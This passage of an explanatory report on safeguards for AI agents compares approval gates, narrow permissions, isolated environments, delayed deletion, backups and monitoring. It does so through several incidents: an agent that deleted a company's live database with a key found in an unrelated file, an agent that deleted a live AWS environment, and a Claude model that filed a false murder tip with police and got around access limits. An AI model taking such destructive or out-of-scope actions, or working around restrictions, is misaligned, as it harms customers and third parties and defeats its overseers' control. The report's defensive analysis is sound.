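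On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-hire firms manage bookings. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a key to PocketOS's account with Railway, which hosted the database, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data. A single request deleted the volume and the backups stored in it within nine seconds.

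Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Neither stopped the request, and Railway's interface carried it out without requiring confirmation. An ordinary approval prompt might not have helped much either. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an approver could easily have assumed, as the agent later said it had, that the volume belonged to staging.

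### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to examine their costs went down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro requests authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers hadn't sought a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

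Amazon published a rebuttal around 20 February, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied that a second incident affected AWS.

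Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role. But something had to use the role to cause the damage, and Amazon did not dispute in its rebuttal that Kiro did. The argument over blame makes little difference to which controls failed, since both accounts describe excessive permissions and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

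### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

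On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. It wrote as someone who claimed to have seen a person "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that Claude had instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

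Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had gone to spam and no detective had acted on it. They then found it in their website's records, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police website had therefore held a separate record of the action from the start, but nobody had compared it with Anthropic's.

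That summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator.

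| Incident | Approval gate | Log | Data ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Nominal: an instruction to freeze changes | Irrelevant to the deletion | Recovery depended on Replit's rollback |
| PocketOS | Nominal: written rules, with no check at Railway | Could explain the deletion but not reverse it | Ineffective: the vendor held the only recent copies |
| Kiro | On by default, but broad permissions made it ineffective | Useful for the review afterwards | Irrelevant: Amazon ran everything itself |
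| False police tip | Absent | Present, but nobody found the entry for 72 days | Helped later: Anthropic could search its own transcripts |

None of the parties reported a tampered log, so hash chains and checkpoints would have changed nothing in these four cases. That doesn't show that tampering is rare, since undetected tampering would go unreported.

The table also doesn't show that approval gates fail when a business builds them properly. None of these agents faced a gate at the service carrying out the action, with approval tied to the action's exact arguments. Such a gate at Railway would have blocked the deletion until someone approved it. But PocketOS couldn't build one there, and a gate in its own harness wouldn't have helped once the agent found a key that bypassed it. An approval gate's protection depends on limits to what the agent can reach by other routes. The three conditions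 don't include those limits, so they aren't enough as businesses usually hear them.

### Controls that don't need a person's attention

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to do it. Requiring approval reduces autonomy. Most of the alternatives reduce the action-space or the damage a bad action can do, and they work just as well when no one is available to review the agent's actions.

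Narrow permissions are the most direct safeguard. The kitchenware shop could give its agent a credential that only lets it refund an existing order to the card that paid for it. A planted email then couldn't make the agent pay a stranger.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower key. Crane writes that every Railway key was effectively all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists keys limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, those keys restrict where an agent can act but not which operations it can perform. So a project key for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database. A buyer should ask for both kinds of restriction.

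An isolated environment gives the agent a copy to work on and no access to the live system. PocketOS had a staging environment, but it wasn't isolated, because the agent could reach a key that gave access to the live system. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The shop can test its own isolation by logging in with the agent's account and trying to reach the live database and an outside website.

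Spending limits would not have helped in these four incidents, since none of them involved repeated payments. They help when an agent repeats a harmful action, but not when one action does all the damage. For example, if the agent misreads the refund policy and starts refunding £45 to everyone who complains, a daily limit of £500 at the payment provider stops it after 11 refunds. An hourly limit on emails works the same way.

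Delayed execution gives people time to cancel. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway extended the delay to that interface after the incident (Railway, 2026). A delay is useful only if somebody notices in time. If the shop is closed for the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, a 48-hour window can end before anyone returns. The system should notify someone outside the office, and the agent shouldn't have permission to shorten the delay.

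Backups are most useful when the agent can't reach them. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Replit's rollback worked even though the agent had said it wouldn't. In both cases the customer learned what could be restored only after losing the data. The shop could find out sooner by restoring last night's copy to a spare system, timing the restore and checking that yesterday's orders are there.

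Automatic monitoring can cover more activity than people can. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reading the flagged transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 85 working years. But such a search only finds harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a tool call before it runs if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a person.

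Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in its October report. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. It evidently doesn't think the tools are enough, since it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm its monitoring is reliable.

| Control | Would probably have limited | Would have done little for |
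|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | All four, if the test agent could read pages but not submit forms | – |
| Isolated environment | Replit, PocketOS, the police tip | Kiro, which engineers had allowed to change a live system |
| Spending limit | None | All four |
| Delayed execution | Replit, PocketOS, perhaps Kiro | The police tip, unless somebody read it first |
| Tested, separate backups | Replit, PocketOS, perhaps the length of the Kiro outage | The police tip |
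| Automatic monitoring | The police tip, and the deletions if it checked actions before they ran | Harm that looks like ordinary work |

### The case for making approval the exception

The best argument for relying mainly on limits is that they work the same way every time. People catch few of the dangerous requests hidden among routine ones, as the experiments with testers showed, and their attention varies from hour to hour. An agent whose credential doesn't allow it to delete a database can't do so however many times it tries. A business can also test a limit in an afternoon, but it needs months of planted requests to measure how reliably a manager catches dangerous ones.

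Limits also cover actions that nobody foresaw. PocketOS could hardly have written an approval rule for deleting a volume with the web-address key, because nobody there knew the key could do that. A key that could not delete volumes would have prevented the deletion anyway.

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), reporting from the Black Hat security conference, predicts that enterprises will deploy agents by the thousands. On a much smaller scale, *Pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete* describes two people running five agents in live use. If each agent asked for approval 20 times a day, the two would face 100 requests a day on top of their own work.

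Undo features further weaken the case for review because they reduce the loss a review could prevent. A review by the more attentive manager in the earlier example pays for itself only when the irrecoverable loss exceeds £400. If being able to undo a mistaken deletion for 48 hours cuts the likely loss from £5,000 to £100, the review costs more than it saves.

### What a limit can't judge

Limits restrict kinds of action, but many harmful actions are of a permitted kind. Emailing suppliers is part of the agent's job, for example, and only the content of an email shows that the attached prices belong to a rival. The false police tip broke none of the explicit rules that Anthropic has described and required no login or personal data, yet almost anyone who read it before it went out would have known not to send it. Anthropic could have banned filling in forms, as it later in effect did by cutting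 off the internet, but a business whose agent has to fill in forms can't do that.

People also set an agent's limits, and they make mistakes that nobody sees until something goes wrong. The role at AWS was too broad, and the key at PocketOS was far more powerful than its owner thought. An approver who gets an unexpected request to delete an environment at least has a chance to ask why the agent can do that.

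A named approval also helps establish responsibility, because it means somebody had the authority to say no and an investigator knows whom to ask. Nobody at Anthropic decided to send the false tip, because Claude submitted it during an automated test. Amazon and the Financial Times could argue over "user error" partly because no second person had approved the change. A named approval doesn't settle who is to blame, though, particularly if the approver had ten seconds and a misleading summary.

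Having a person involved does not guarantee that mistakes will be caught. In March Amazon described an incident on its retail site in which an engineer made a faulty change after following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the mistake spread further than it should have, which is another argument for limits.

The two sides disagree more about whether actions should need approval by default than about the design. Someone has to approve the agent's limits, and that decision deserves more care than any single refund because it governs thousands of them. Within those limits, the evidence favours letting reversible actions run without individual approval. The case for approval is strongest when an action can't be undone and whether it is harmful depends on its meaning, as with the supplier's prices or the tip. If the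 agent doesn't need a kind of access, removing it is better than requiring approval to use it.

### What data ownership does after an accident

Data ownership wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, since the company presumably owned all its booking data already. It had no recent copy stored elsewhere, so for more than a day its recovery depended on whether Railway could find one.

Records held by other companies replaced some of the lost data. Crane spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild bookings from Stripe, which processed their payments, and from calendars and confirmation emails. The work was slow and left gaps. Stripe, for example, went on billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database. The shop could similarly rebuild its refund records from the payment provider's statement, which lists the amounts but not the complaints behind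 them.

Ownership also affects who can investigate. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts because it held them, but a deployer can't do that if its vendor holds the only log. Crane advised other customers to reconsider Railway, but that advice is practical only for customers who can take their data elsewhere. An independent nightly copy makes it much easier to leave.

### What a small firm would pay

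None of the parties to these incidents has published what the three controls would cost a firm like the shop, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the manager's time is worth £30 an hour, the rate behind the earlier £2 review:

| Task | Time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Approving six requests a day | 4 minutes each, 250 days | £3,000 |
| Comparing the log with outside records | 2 hours a month | £720 |
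| Testing a restore and rehearsing an exit | 2 eight-hour days a year | £480 |
| **Total** | | **£4,200** |

These figures exclude software, storage and the developer's setup work. They also depend on the vendor providing a usable gate and export, which a small customer can seldom demand. Still, approvals account for about 70% of the total. Better limits that cut approval requests from six a day to two would save £2,000 a year and give the manager more time for each remaining request.

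Small firms may be short of people as well as money. In a firm of two, the person who sets up the agent may also hold its keys and approve its requests, which leaves one person doing duties that are meant to be separate. An outside accountant can hold the log's checkpoints and review the monthly comparison, but can't be available all day to approve refunds. If the only approver is on holiday, a gate that refuses by default stops any work that needs approval.

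A firm this size will probably build its controls in stages. Removing keys the agent doesn't need and copying the data somewhere the agent can't reach might take a day or two, and would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble. The firm can then add a gate on the few irreversible actions before it gives the agent permission to perform them.
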